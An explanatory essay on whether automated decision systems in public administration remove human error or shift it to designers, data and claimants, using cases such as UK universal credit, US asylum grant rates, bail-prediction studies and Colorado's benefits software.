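# Whether automated systems remove human error from public administration or move it, and how they can be corrected

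## How public decisions are automated and what counts as an error

Public administration is the part of government that applies general rules to particular people. Its officials pay pensions, refuse visas, allocate school places and send tax bills. They have long used machines for this work. Jennifer Raso and Victoria Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy* (2024), go back to a calculating device for the 1890 United States census, and date the spread of computers through government offices to the 1970s. More recently, agencies have also handed some of the decisions to software. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or in practice determines, without a person weighing the case.

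People disagree about how automation affects mistakes. Some think it removes human error, both noise (unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases) and bias (error that leans in one direction on average). Others think it only moves errors from caseworkers to the people who design the system, supply its data or have to deal with its output. Still others think the technology matters less than the institution using it, which determines whether anyone finds and corrects a mistake.

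### One claim from statute to appeal

Universal credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age in Britain, is a good example of how a public decision is made, because judges have publicly examined its workings in detail. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020) concerned four working mothers, including Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month. Maya, an invented claimant in a similar position, is a single mother who rents her home and works in a school kitchen. Her employer pays her £500 on the last working day of each month.

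The Welfare Reform Act 2012 first sets the basic formula for a Universal Credit award, which is a maximum amount minus a deduction for income. The maximum is made up of allowances for the claimant, her children, her housing and needs such as disability. Ministers then set the figures and definitions by regulation. Only people act at this stage, and they have real choices. The Act would have allowed ministers to average a claimant's earnings over a period, but they chose to base each monthly award on the "actual amounts received in that period" (regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013). They also chose to start each claimant's monthly period on the date of her claim.

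Policy officials then write guidance, which tells staff how the department reads the regulations. For the parts a computer will handle, analysts restate the law and guidance as business rules, the written conditions that programmers turn into code. Regulation 54 might become "add up every payment dated between the first and last day of the period". Whoever writes that line is interpreting the law for every claimant. This requires judgment, since two courts later read the same regulation differently.

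The next stage is data collection. Maya fills in an online form, proves her identity online and books an interview, where she first meets an official. Her employer reports her pay to the tax authority, which passes the figure to the Department for Work and Pensions. If no figure arrives, the regulations treat her earnings as nil. Officials may set the feed aside when a report is late or incorrect, but not when a correct report arrives on an awkward date.

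The software now works out the award. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a benefit decision may be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The department nevertheless maintains that it makes no automated decisions. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the department describes its software as replacing "rules-based processing steps" on the way to a decision that remains the minister's. The distinction makes little difference to Maya, whose payment depends on a calculation that no person considers, but it may matter in court. A writer in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, points out that the 1998 Act presumes a human is responsible for the computer, and that a lack of human oversight may be unlawful in itself, either as improper delegation or as "fettering", where an authority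 follows a rule so rigidly that it stops considering the individual.

Maya learns the result through an online journal, where software writes many of the messages, service centre staff write others, and her caseworker writes a few. If she thinks the figure is wrong, she can ask the department to look again and then appeal to an independent tribunal. People then examine her case again. Johnson's wages were recorded correctly and her complaint was about the method, so she needed judicial review, in which a court rules on whether a public body has acted lawfully. She brought her claim in April 2018, and the Court of Appeal gave judgment in June 2020.

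### Four kinds of system

This sequence can involve several kinds of software, which go wrong in different ways. With coded eligibility rules, programmers write out the conditions and the program applies them. Maya's monthly calculation works this way, as does Norway's child benefit, where software identifies recipients from government databases and sends the money. Raso and Adelmant note that neither a caseworker nor a parent has to do anything.

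Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person and acts on any discrepancy. Authorities in the United States and Australia have compared tax records with benefit records and issued debt notices automatically, many of them wrong. Recipients have to prove that they owe nothing, often without knowing what triggered the notice.

A predictive score uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely it is that, for example, a claimant is committing fraud or a visitor will overstay. The French welfare agency scored claimants for fraud risk. Soizic Pénicaud, a digital rights researcher, and several civil society groups obtained the details in November 2023 through freedom of information requests. According to *The algorithmic administration*, by the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, the system treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people in general as potential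 fraud risks, and it affected 13 million households. An agency can also let a risk rating approve applications but not refuse them. A Canadian tool approves tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens when it rates them low-risk, and sends the rest to an official.

The newest systems are language models, which generate text from patterns in a very large body of earlier text. Austria's employment service introduced a €300,000 chatbot, built on ChatGPT, to answer jobseekers' questions about careers, and it recommended gender studies to women and IT to men. That chatbot only answers questions, but an agency could use the same technology much closer to the decision. A model could summarise Maya's file for her caseworker, or it could send her a message, change her record or suspend a payment itself. Even a summary could determine the outcome in practice, because if it leaves out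 the one message in which she explained a missed appointment, the official who signs the decision may never learn of the explanation.

### Three ways for a decision to be wrong

A decision can be wrong because it breaks the law, rests on a bad prediction, or defeats the purpose of the programme. The first kind of error is the most familiar. In Denmark, a private consultancy built a tool to apply a rule about 225 hours of work in the previous year. A software error wrongly cut many people's benefits, and municipalities had to recheck every case by hand, which took between 30 minutes and three hours per case.

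Maya's case is harder. She claimed on the last day of a month, so each of her assessment periods runs from the last day of one month to the last but one of the next. In 2020 the 31st of May was a Sunday. Her employer therefore paid her on Friday 29 May, and that wage landed in the same period as April's, which had arrived on 30 April. The following period contained no wage at all. At the rates then in force the department deducted 63% of whatever she earned above a "work allowance" of £292. With a maximum award of £950, the sums are these:

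| Assessment period | Wages counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | £500 | 63% of £208 = £131.04 | £818.96 |
| 30 April to 30 May | £1,000 | 63% of £708 = £446.04 | £503.96 |
| 31 May to 29 June | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Over the two months she receives £1,453.96 in benefit, £183.96 less than the £1,637.92 she would have received over two ordinary months. The difference is 63% of the £292 work allowance, which she could not use in the month with no wage and cannot carry over.

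Under the wording of regulation 54, the program has made no mistake, and it made no predictions that could be wrong. Yet Maya has lost money because her payday fell on a Sunday, even though the government had promoted universal credit as fairer and better able to tackle poverty and worklessness. The claimants in *Johnson* told the court that the swings had also led to overdraft fees, expensive short-term loans and rent arrears.

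Both courts found that the department had acted unlawfully, but for different reasons. The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, thought that the department had misread regulation 54, and that the wording already required an adjustment when a wage related to a different period. The Court of Appeal, as Claire Hall explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, accepted the department's reading but found it irrational to offer these claimants no other method of calculation. (Irrationality is a demanding test in English public law, met roughly when no reasonable authority could have acted in this way.) On that view, the code followed the regulation correctly, but the regulation's method served its purpose so badly that it was unlawful.

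The department argued in the Court of Appeal that a system calculating awards for millions of people every month needs clear inputs and cannot check which month a wage really belongs to. Lady Justice Rose was not persuaded. According to JUSTICE, she suggested that when a usual payday falls on a non-banking day, two roughly equal payments probably mean that one salary came early, and the program could move the second into the next period. Programmers had already refined the system many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The legal scholar Jed Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, calls the double counting an arbitrary consequence of the system's design. That seems right, though the design includes the regulation as well as the code.

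Maya can also run into the remaining kind of error. Suppose the department scores accounts for possible fraud, and a sudden jump in income raises the score. Her doubled wage in May sends her file to an investigator, who finds every payslip in order. The check may have been lawful, and protecting public money is a proper aim, but the prediction was wrong. A score can also be accurate but unlawful. Counting a claimant's disability against her might make the score more accurate, but that would not settle whether the law permits it.

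In a fraud check, a false positive is an honest claimant whom the system flags, like Maya, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. In a test where the positive result is "eligible", a false positive means paying someone who is not entitled, and a false negative means refusing someone who is. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which result counts as positive.

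A fraud score can catch most fraud and still flag mostly honest people. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and that a score flags 80% of them along with 10% of the other 9,800. It finds 160 of the 200 and misses 40, but it also flags 980 honest people, who make up 86% of everyone on the investigators' list. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud. How strict it should be depends on what happens to people on the list. A quick look at a payslip is a small burden, while a suspended payment may cause someone to lose her home.

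### What caseworkers decide

Maya's award left almost nothing to anyone's judgement, but many public decisions involve discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing a person's circumstances. The classic account is Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky, an American political scientist, grouped caseworkers with teachers, police officers and judges as "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do it. His central claim is that their decisions, and the routines they invent to cope with their workload, effectively become the policy. For example, a caseworker with too many files will sort people into types, even if the legislature has promised them individual attention.

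Lipsky thought tighter rules were only a limited remedy. Some situations are too complicated for instructions to cover, and others call for a response to the person, as when a judge weighs the circumstances of an offence. He added that discretion sustains workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Adding rules may even backfire, as it did with welfare regulations, which were so long and changed so often that staff could apply only the most basic of them consistently. He accepted that some work, such as handling gun permit applications, involves little discretion, and a benefit calculation like Maya's is surely work of this kind.

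Lipsky gives an example from Boston, where the city's housing authority was under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially. In December 1968 it adopted a rule that applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Many employees objected, particularly on behalf of the elderly poor whites who lived in the better projects. They stretched the exceptions, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and found and processed the files they wanted to while leaving others lost. Their discretion plainly came from both the pressures of the job and their own values, although Chang and Brewer (2022), reviewing the research since Lipsky, read him as tracing discretion to the pressures alone. The staff had no discretion in the legal sense, since no law gave them the power to favour anyone, but Lipsky's term also covers the latitude that people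 have because nobody can check them.

Some later commentators have argued that managers have closed that gap with procedures, budgets and surveillance. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* contrasts this claim with Lipsky's doubts that such a system could run so smoothly.

Officials can also use this discretion to show mercy. When New York State imposed mandatory sentences on drug dealers, a methadone patient who sold a single dose faced life imprisonment. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, began charging such people with lesser offences whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done. This defeated the purpose of the law, which was to stop officials from making that judgement. Lipsky thought the public wants both impartiality and compassion from its agencies, and he expected reformers to keep alternating between restricting discretion and expanding it.

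## The case that automation reduces error

People who want to automate public decisions usually begin their case with the officials who make them now. Discretion allowed Richard Kuh to spare a methadone patient a life sentence, but it also allowed Boston's housing staff to lose the files of applicants they did not favour. Applicants cannot choose which kind of official they get, whereas a program will at least apply the same rule to all of them.

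The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai make this argument more generally in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022). They argue that government already runs on algorithms, in a loose sense of the word, because brains process information through neural networks, and legislatures, courts and agencies reach collective decisions by set procedures. Critics call government software complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, but Coglianese and Lai think human algorithms are arguably more complex than digital ones and easier to abuse. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, they note that administrators make mistakes simply because they are human. Coglianese's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) lists some of the human failings involved, including susceptibility to overpersuasion and implicit racial and gender bias.

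An agency considering a tool should therefore compare it with its present staff, rather than with an ideal official who never gets tired or takes a dislike to anyone. It should also judge the software by its actual performance. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to decide case by case, asking whether a task meets the preconditions for successful machine learning and whether the tool would demonstrably improve on the status quo. The argument therefore depends on how well officials actually perform, which researchers have measured in several ways.

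### Two judges in the same building

In the US asylum system, a clerk randomly assigns each application to an asylum officer or an immigration judge. Over many cases, two judges in the same court should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so a large difference in how often they grant asylum probably comes from the judges. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with decisions on appeal.

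Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Half of the Miami judges granted asylum to Colombians at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average for those cases. Among asylum officers in one regional office, grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. An applicant's chances also varied with the quality of legal representation and the judge's gender and previous career.

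We can tell that something went wrong without knowing which Colombians deserved asylum. Suppose the two Miami judges had each decided the same 100 claims. One would have granted 5 and the other 88, so they would have disagreed on at least 83. If each claim has one right answer, one of the judges would have been wrong in each disagreement, making at least 83 of their 200 decisions wrong.

More recent grant rates vary just as widely. TRAC, a nonpartisan project that publishes data on the immigration courts, found that rates among San Francisco judges ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% over the six years up to August 2025. These figures are harder to interpret because they do not compare applicants of one nationality, and some judges hear more cases from people in detention or without lawyers. But differences in caseload are unlikely to explain a gap of 92 percentage points.

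Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and a more effective and independent appeal process, and they declined to recommend quotas for judges. Their findings are a reason to address inconsistency, but automation is only one of several ways to do that.

### What a consistent rule removes

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote the best-known general account of this problem, *Noise* (2021). They use a standard result from statistics that splits error into two parts:

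mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here the error in an award is the amount paid minus the correct amount. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around that average. Suppose a disabled man should receive £100 a week for help at home, and five caseworkers assess his file independently.

| Caseworker | Award | Error | Error squared |
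|---|---|---|---|
| A | £70 | −£30 | 900 |
| B | £80 | −£20 | 400 |
| C | £90 | −£10 | 100 |
| D | £100 | £0 | 0 |
| E | £110 | +£10 | 100 |
| Average | £90 | −£10 | 300 |

The bias is −£10, or 100 when squared. The awards differ from their average of £90 by −£20, −£10, £0, £10 and £20, and the average of the squared differences is 200. The noise is the square root of 200, or about £14. The squared bias and the squared noise add up to 300.

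Suppose the agency replaces the caseworkers with a program that always awards £90 in a case like this. That removes the noise, which made up two-thirds of the mean squared error, even though nobody has worked out the right award. This is the strongest part of the case for automation. An agency can measure its noise by giving the same file to several people, and can remove it by adopting almost any fixed rule near their average.

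The remaining third is bias, which the program does not change. The man, like everyone else in his position, is now certain to be £10 short, whereas before he had a one in five chance of getting the right amount. The program has therefore raised the share of wrong decisions from 80% to 100%.

Squaring the errors hides this, because it makes a £30 shortfall count nine times as much as a £10 one. That weighting is reasonable for someone who has rent to pay. But the formula also gives the same weight to a £30 overpayment as to a £30 shortfall, and few claimants would consider the two equally bad.

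A consistent rule can also be less accurate than inconsistent people. If the program always awarded £80, its mean squared error would be 400, against 300 for the caseworkers. A fixed award is more accurate than these five caseworkers only if it falls within about £17 of the right amount, and an agency cannot check that without knowing the right amount.

Officials are inconsistent with themselves as well as with each other. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge treats cases differently from day to day. A review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls it bias when one judge grants parole in 5% of cases and another in 95% of the same cases. Bias is a fair description of each judge's own leaning, but the difference between the judges is noise for the prisoner, who does not choose the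 judge.

Noise may now be falling in the asylum courts without decisions getting better. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges refused 94% of asylum cases in June 2026 and granted 5.5%. The administration has replaced much of the bench, but judges who stayed are also refusing more cases. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. When a court refuses nearly everyone, most of its judges must have similar grant rates, close to zero. Grant rates can't show whether the judges are also making fewer mistakes, because that depends on how many of the applicants qualified for asylum.

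### How often officials are wrong

Finding out how often officials are wrong requires checking their decisions against a standard. Agencies often do this themselves, and the US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how poorly such checks can work. The Board hears veterans' appeals, mostly about disability compensation, and its roughly 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year.

For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly chose 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for an extra check by a team of full-time staff attorneys. Attorneys who found a legal error wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. This was a natural experiment, because random selection made the checked and unchecked drafts alike on average. If the checks worked, veterans should have appealed the checked decisions less often, and courts should have overturned fewer of them.

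In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals and found that quality review had no appreciable effect on either appeals or reversals. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office.

The Board told Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), when reviewers had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case came back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this rate can't be applied to all the Board's decisions, but it suggests that the reviewers were passing many decisions that would not hold up in court.

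Ho and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the reviewers' findings to calculate its accuracy score, so every error they recorded made the Board look worse, and the reviewers applied a very forgiving standard. A companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, describes years of halting efforts at quality assurance at three federal agencies, as managers tried to balance the number of decisions against their quality. The federal auditor, GAO, has since reported that the Board also monitors what happens to its decisions in court but has not fully assessed the causes of its most common errors.

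Supporters of automation can fairly conclude from this that adding people to check other people's work is expensive and may achieve nothing. It is less clear that software would have avoided the problem, since an agency that marks its own work generously could mark a program's work generously too.

Britain has better figures because a specialist team checks a sample of benefit claims each year and works out what each award should have been. Disability Living Allowance is a useful test of human judgement, since officials have to decide how much care or help getting around a disabled person needs. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that 9 in 100 of these claims were wrong, up from 4 in 100 two years earlier. The department was underpaying 7 in 100 and overpaying 2. It attributes all the underpayments, which came to 2.3% of spending on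 the benefit, to its own incorrect decisions about what people were due.

The State Pension depends mainly on a record of National Insurance contributions, and nobody has to assess the pensioner. Pension claims were wrong almost as often as disability claims, at 7 in 100, but the errors were much smaller. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives overpayments of 0.2% and underpayments of 0.3%. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that an underpaid disability claim was short by about a third of an average award, and an underpaid pension by about 6%.

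This comparison favours rules applied to records, but it is weak evidence because a pension is easier to calculate than a person's need for care. Officials also assess claims for Personal Independence Payment, another disability benefit, and overpayments from their incorrect decisions amounted to only 0.1% of spending on it. Error rates for human judgement therefore vary, even within one department.

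For universal credit, the Department for Work and Pensions receives details of employees' wages automatically, as it did with Maya's, whereas self-employed people have to report their own earnings. Fraud through under-declared earnings amounted to 1.5% of spending on universal credit in 2025–26, and the department says that this mostly involved self-employed people. The automatic feed probably prevents some false and mistaken declarations, although income from self-employment is harder to establish by any method.

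The National Audit Office has found another place where more automation might help. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, the department sometimes blames the claimant, even though it pays the other benefit and has the correct figure in its own records. It overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of income from other benefits. The auditors think more integrated use of the department's data could cut such overpayments significantly. The software would only need to look up a figure, without making judgements or predicting anyone's behaviour.

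Official error as a whole came to £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments that year. The figures for the previous year were similar, and Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* reports that MPs told the department to take its own mistakes as seriously as claimants'. Even these totals are incomplete, because the checkers ask whether an award follows the rules. Before the Court of Appeal's ruling, they would presumably have passed Maya's award for the month with two wages as correct.

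### Formulas against experts

The software described so far only applies rules or looks things up. Supporters of automation also claim that a formula can predict what people will do better than officials can. This matters whenever an agency has to predict who will commit fraud, miss a court date or harm a child. The evidence goes back to *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which the American psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1954.

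Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from the same information about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over informally, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies across a wide range of subjects and concluded that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. The clinician did better in only about one study in twenty, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

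Many of the results described as "equal to or superior to" are ties. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were only "somewhat" more accurate. A formula is therefore rarely less accurate than a practitioner, but its advantage may be small. Equal accuracy could still be enough for a government agency, since a formula costs very little to apply to each additional case.

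Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in the 1970s that the formula can be very simple. He took a few measurements relevant to the outcome, put them on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. These sums often predicted the outcome better than experts did. He also discussed models fitted to an expert's own past judgements, which tended to predict better than that expert. Such a model has no information that the expert lacked, but it applies the expert's usual policy every time, while the expert drifts away from it when tired, distracted or impressed by an irrelevant detail. In terms of the error formula, the model keeps the expert's bias and removes the noise.

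Later research suggests that people are better at collecting information than at combining it into a decision. A caseworker might therefore interview the claimant, record what she learns, and use a formula to weigh it.

Meehl also recognised that a formula can fail when it leaves out a decisive fact. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person who knew this would disregard the equation. Public administration has many such cases, such as a claimant who missed an appointment because her mother had died that morning. But most cases are ordinary, and people who look for exceptions tend to find too many. Whether officials can spot the real exceptions is a separate question from whether they predict well on average.

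Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that people do worse than algorithms because they use mental shortcuts, which produce predictable mistakes. Algorithms use statistical predictors instead, so they can reduce or even eliminate those mistakes. On his account, algorithms can therefore remove some bias as well as make decisions more consistent. His main example comes from American bail hearings.

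### The bail study

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often must decide whether to release the defendant or detain him until trial. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict who would fail to appear in court. They asked what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to detain.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports the researchers' finding that, with the same number of people in detention, failures to appear could fall by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%. Alternatively, the courts could detain 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The researchers described the 24.7% as a reduction in crime, but the digest shows that it refers to missed court dates.

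Any such claim is hard to test, because nobody knows whether a person jailed before trial would have appeared in court if the judge had released him. Outcomes are known only for the people judges released, and judges did not choose them at random.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing judges who differ in leniency but receive cases more or less at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. Now suppose the algorithm detains the 10 it rates as most risky among the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes for all 90 are on record, because the lenient judge released them. If 7 of those 10 failed to appear, 11 failures remain among the other 80. Together, the lenient judge and the algorithm would have detained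 20 people, as many as the strict judge, with three fewer failures to appear.

This comparison can test what happens when a court detains more people than its lenient judges do, but not what happens when it releases people whom even those judges detained. The headline simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so it has to estimate how they would have behaved from the records of similar people who went free. If judges noticed something in the courtroom that was missing from the file, such as a threat to a witness, the estimate would be too optimistic.

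According to *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the strictest judges detain people of all kinds, rather than just lowering the bar for risk and detaining the next most dangerous. With an algorithm's risk predictions, they could have jailed the same number of defendants and achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime, or achieved the same reduction while jailing only 48.2% as many.

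Judges generally do worst with the riskiest defendants, which Sunstein attributes to "current offence bias". They give too much weight to the current charge, and so release dangerous people charged with minor offences and detain fairly safe people charged with serious ones. If Sunstein is right, the algorithm corrects a mistake that judges share, which greater agreement among them would not have removed.

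These figures come from simulations, and a court that introduced the algorithm might not achieve them, partly because judges often override such scores.

### Predicting and deciding

A judge who ignores a good prediction may be making a mistake, or she may care about something the prediction doesn't measure. She might think that one violent crime is worse than ten missed court dates, or want to avoid adding to racial inequality in the jails. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates could then be more accurate than she is and still lead to decisions she would have good reason to reject.

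In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the courts could have these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These results answer the two versions of the objection for which the researchers had data, but they don't address the case of a judge who released a man because he was the only person looking after his children. She may have knowingly accepted a slightly higher risk.

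Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, write that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at making the best decision "in furtherance of a specified goal". How good the decision is therefore depends heavily on the goal specified. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the outcome it predicts reflect past discrimination. For example, an algorithm that predicts arrests will rate people as riskier if they live where the police make more arrests. He still thinks a properly constructed algorithm holds great promise for an agency that wants to eliminate discrimination.

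Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the case in this section the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. In their view, a machine decides in a different way from a human, rather than in the same way without the bias, and may leave out moral considerations that a person would have weighed. Their objection has merit for bail and asylum decisions, but is much weaker against a program that looks up which other benefits a claimant receives.

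The bail study could use court records of whether released defendants appeared. Many public decisions, including those on asylum, leave no comparable record. If the government refuses a woman's claim and deports her, it will rarely learn whether she was in danger, and if it grants the claim, it will not learn what would have happened had she gone home. A developer who wanted to automate asylum decisions would therefore probably have to train the program on judges' past decisions. A program trained on the Miami cases would give two similar Colombians the same answer, and its grant rate would fall somewhere between that of the judge who granted 5% and that of the judge who granted 88%, but a program trained on the decisions of June 2026 would refuse almost everyone.

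## The case that automation moves error elsewhere

If five caseworkers would award a disabled man different amounts, a program that gives everyone in his position £90 a week removes the disagreement, but somebody still had to choose that amount. Critics think the case for automation overlooks the people who make such choices. Software designers are as fallible as caseworkers, they rarely meet a claimant, and their mistakes affect everyone in the same position.

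### From caseworkers to designers

The best-known version of this argument is in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which traces two Dutch services, student grants and traffic fines, from paper files to almost complete automation.

The officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

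Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To automate each task, the agency had to standardise the one before it. Printed letters required fixed categories of decision, which required a fixed method of assessment, which required the same information from every student. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided alone. Students later began entering their own data, and the clerks' jobs started to disappear too.

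Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a move from street-level to screen-level to system-level bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge cases. In a screen-level one, a computer largely determines the decision. In a system-level one, nobody looks at a case unless the citizen objects, and the staff who matter most are those who design the software and connect it to other agencies' systems.

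Traffic fines changed in the same way. Before 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. The law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis accept much of the case for automation, since a computer cannot judge applicants by things like whether they came by car. But they argue that discretion has moved to the system's designers, who choose the definitions and decide what vague terms mean, as the analysts who coded regulation 54 for universal credit had to do. The designers of the Dutch student finance system coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis also think that rigid rules can be arbitrary, because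 they ignore facts that ought to matter.

In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found that the change had gone further. By 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The designers had also gained freedom. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes its own changes to the software. Data analysts, a newer profession, search the records for patterns that might indicate fraud. Managers and ministers still have to approve what these people propose, so their power is informal, as the caseworkers' power often was.

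Researchers disagree about how completely discretion has moved. Zouridis and colleagues cite Dutch work that found frontline staff keep some room for interpretation and that computers hide it. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviewed 21 empirical studies and found that the effect depends on the sector. Employment services lost the most discretion and police officers kept the most, although the review included only one study of policing. The theory seems to fit best where it was first applied, in large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed rules.

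### Where the errors go

Mistakes can enter an automated system when someone translates a rule into code, chooses the data, sets a threshold or buys software from a contractor. The claimant often has to find them.

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, is the classic study of translating rules into code. In American law, an agency that makes a general rule usually has to publish it and hear comments, while an agency that decides one person's case has to give that person notice and a hearing. Citron argues that a programmer who changes a rule while coding it has in effect made a new rule, which the public never saw and which is then used to decide individual cases.

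Her main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One applied income limits that no law authorised, and so denied patients with breast or cervical cancer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Another refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, against state law. Other errors gave food stamps to students who did not work enough hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Caseworkers had to enter false information to get around its errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for doing so.

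These distortions arise partly because programmers are not experts in benefits law, computer languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones, and programmers prefer yes-or-no questions. Citron notes that officials can also be to blame, because an agency may automate an unofficial practice that its frontline staff invented. She calls Colorado a worst case and adds that smaller distortions elsewhere are more likely to stay hidden.

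The difficulty of coding a policy can affect whether an agency adopts it. Citron quotes a legal services worker who said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been hard and expensive to automate.

Data can introduce errors even when the code is right. Dutch agencies reuse each other's records, sometimes when they define a term in only roughly the same way. Registering a birth triggers a child benefit award, which leads another agency's computer to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement. A mistake at the start can therefore affect every later decision, and the staff who made it may never learn of its effects.

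Predictive systems can also pick up past discrimination from their data, as Sunstein concedes. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, points out that agencies often train fraud models on records of past enforcement. If investigators used to look harder at poor families, the model will treat poverty as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for fraud. His opinion piece cites the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where the system treated low income and dual nationality as signs of deceit.

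A threshold replaces a choice that many officials used to make case by case with a single number. An official who is too suspicious affects only the people whose files she handles, while a change to the threshold can affect many more. The Dutch tax authority's fraud rules pick out roughly a tenth of returns for an official to examine. If the rules picked out 11% instead, another 110,000 people would have their returns checked.

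Governments often buy the software, which leaves a contractor to turn the agency's rules into code. By Citron's count, 38 states had hired contractors to build and oversee their Medicaid computer systems, and 20 of them had hired the same company, EDS, which also designed Colorado's benefits system. EDS had not tested that system for mistakes in the policy it contained, and Colorado introduced it statewide after a trial of only 20 days in a few counties. Using one contractor for many programmes saves money but makes the designer less likely to know the law behind each one.

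Claimants have to get the remaining errors corrected. Zouridis and colleagues write that agencies expect citizens to point out mistakes in their data, although the correction procedure does not always work. A federal system for tracing parents who owed child support once wrongly identified a man as owing $206,000, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices automatically, also left people to contest errors themselves.

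Some claimants cannot object at all. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form, which was the only way to apply, had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, though state law allowed such applications. Staff could not override the form.

Citron explains why a hearing may not help. When American courts decide how much procedure a person is due, they weigh its cost against its likely benefit. An expert who can work out why the program refused a claim is expensive, and the sum at stake in a single case is usually small, so a court will probably not require one. The expert's analysis might help thousands of other people, but their cases are heard separately.

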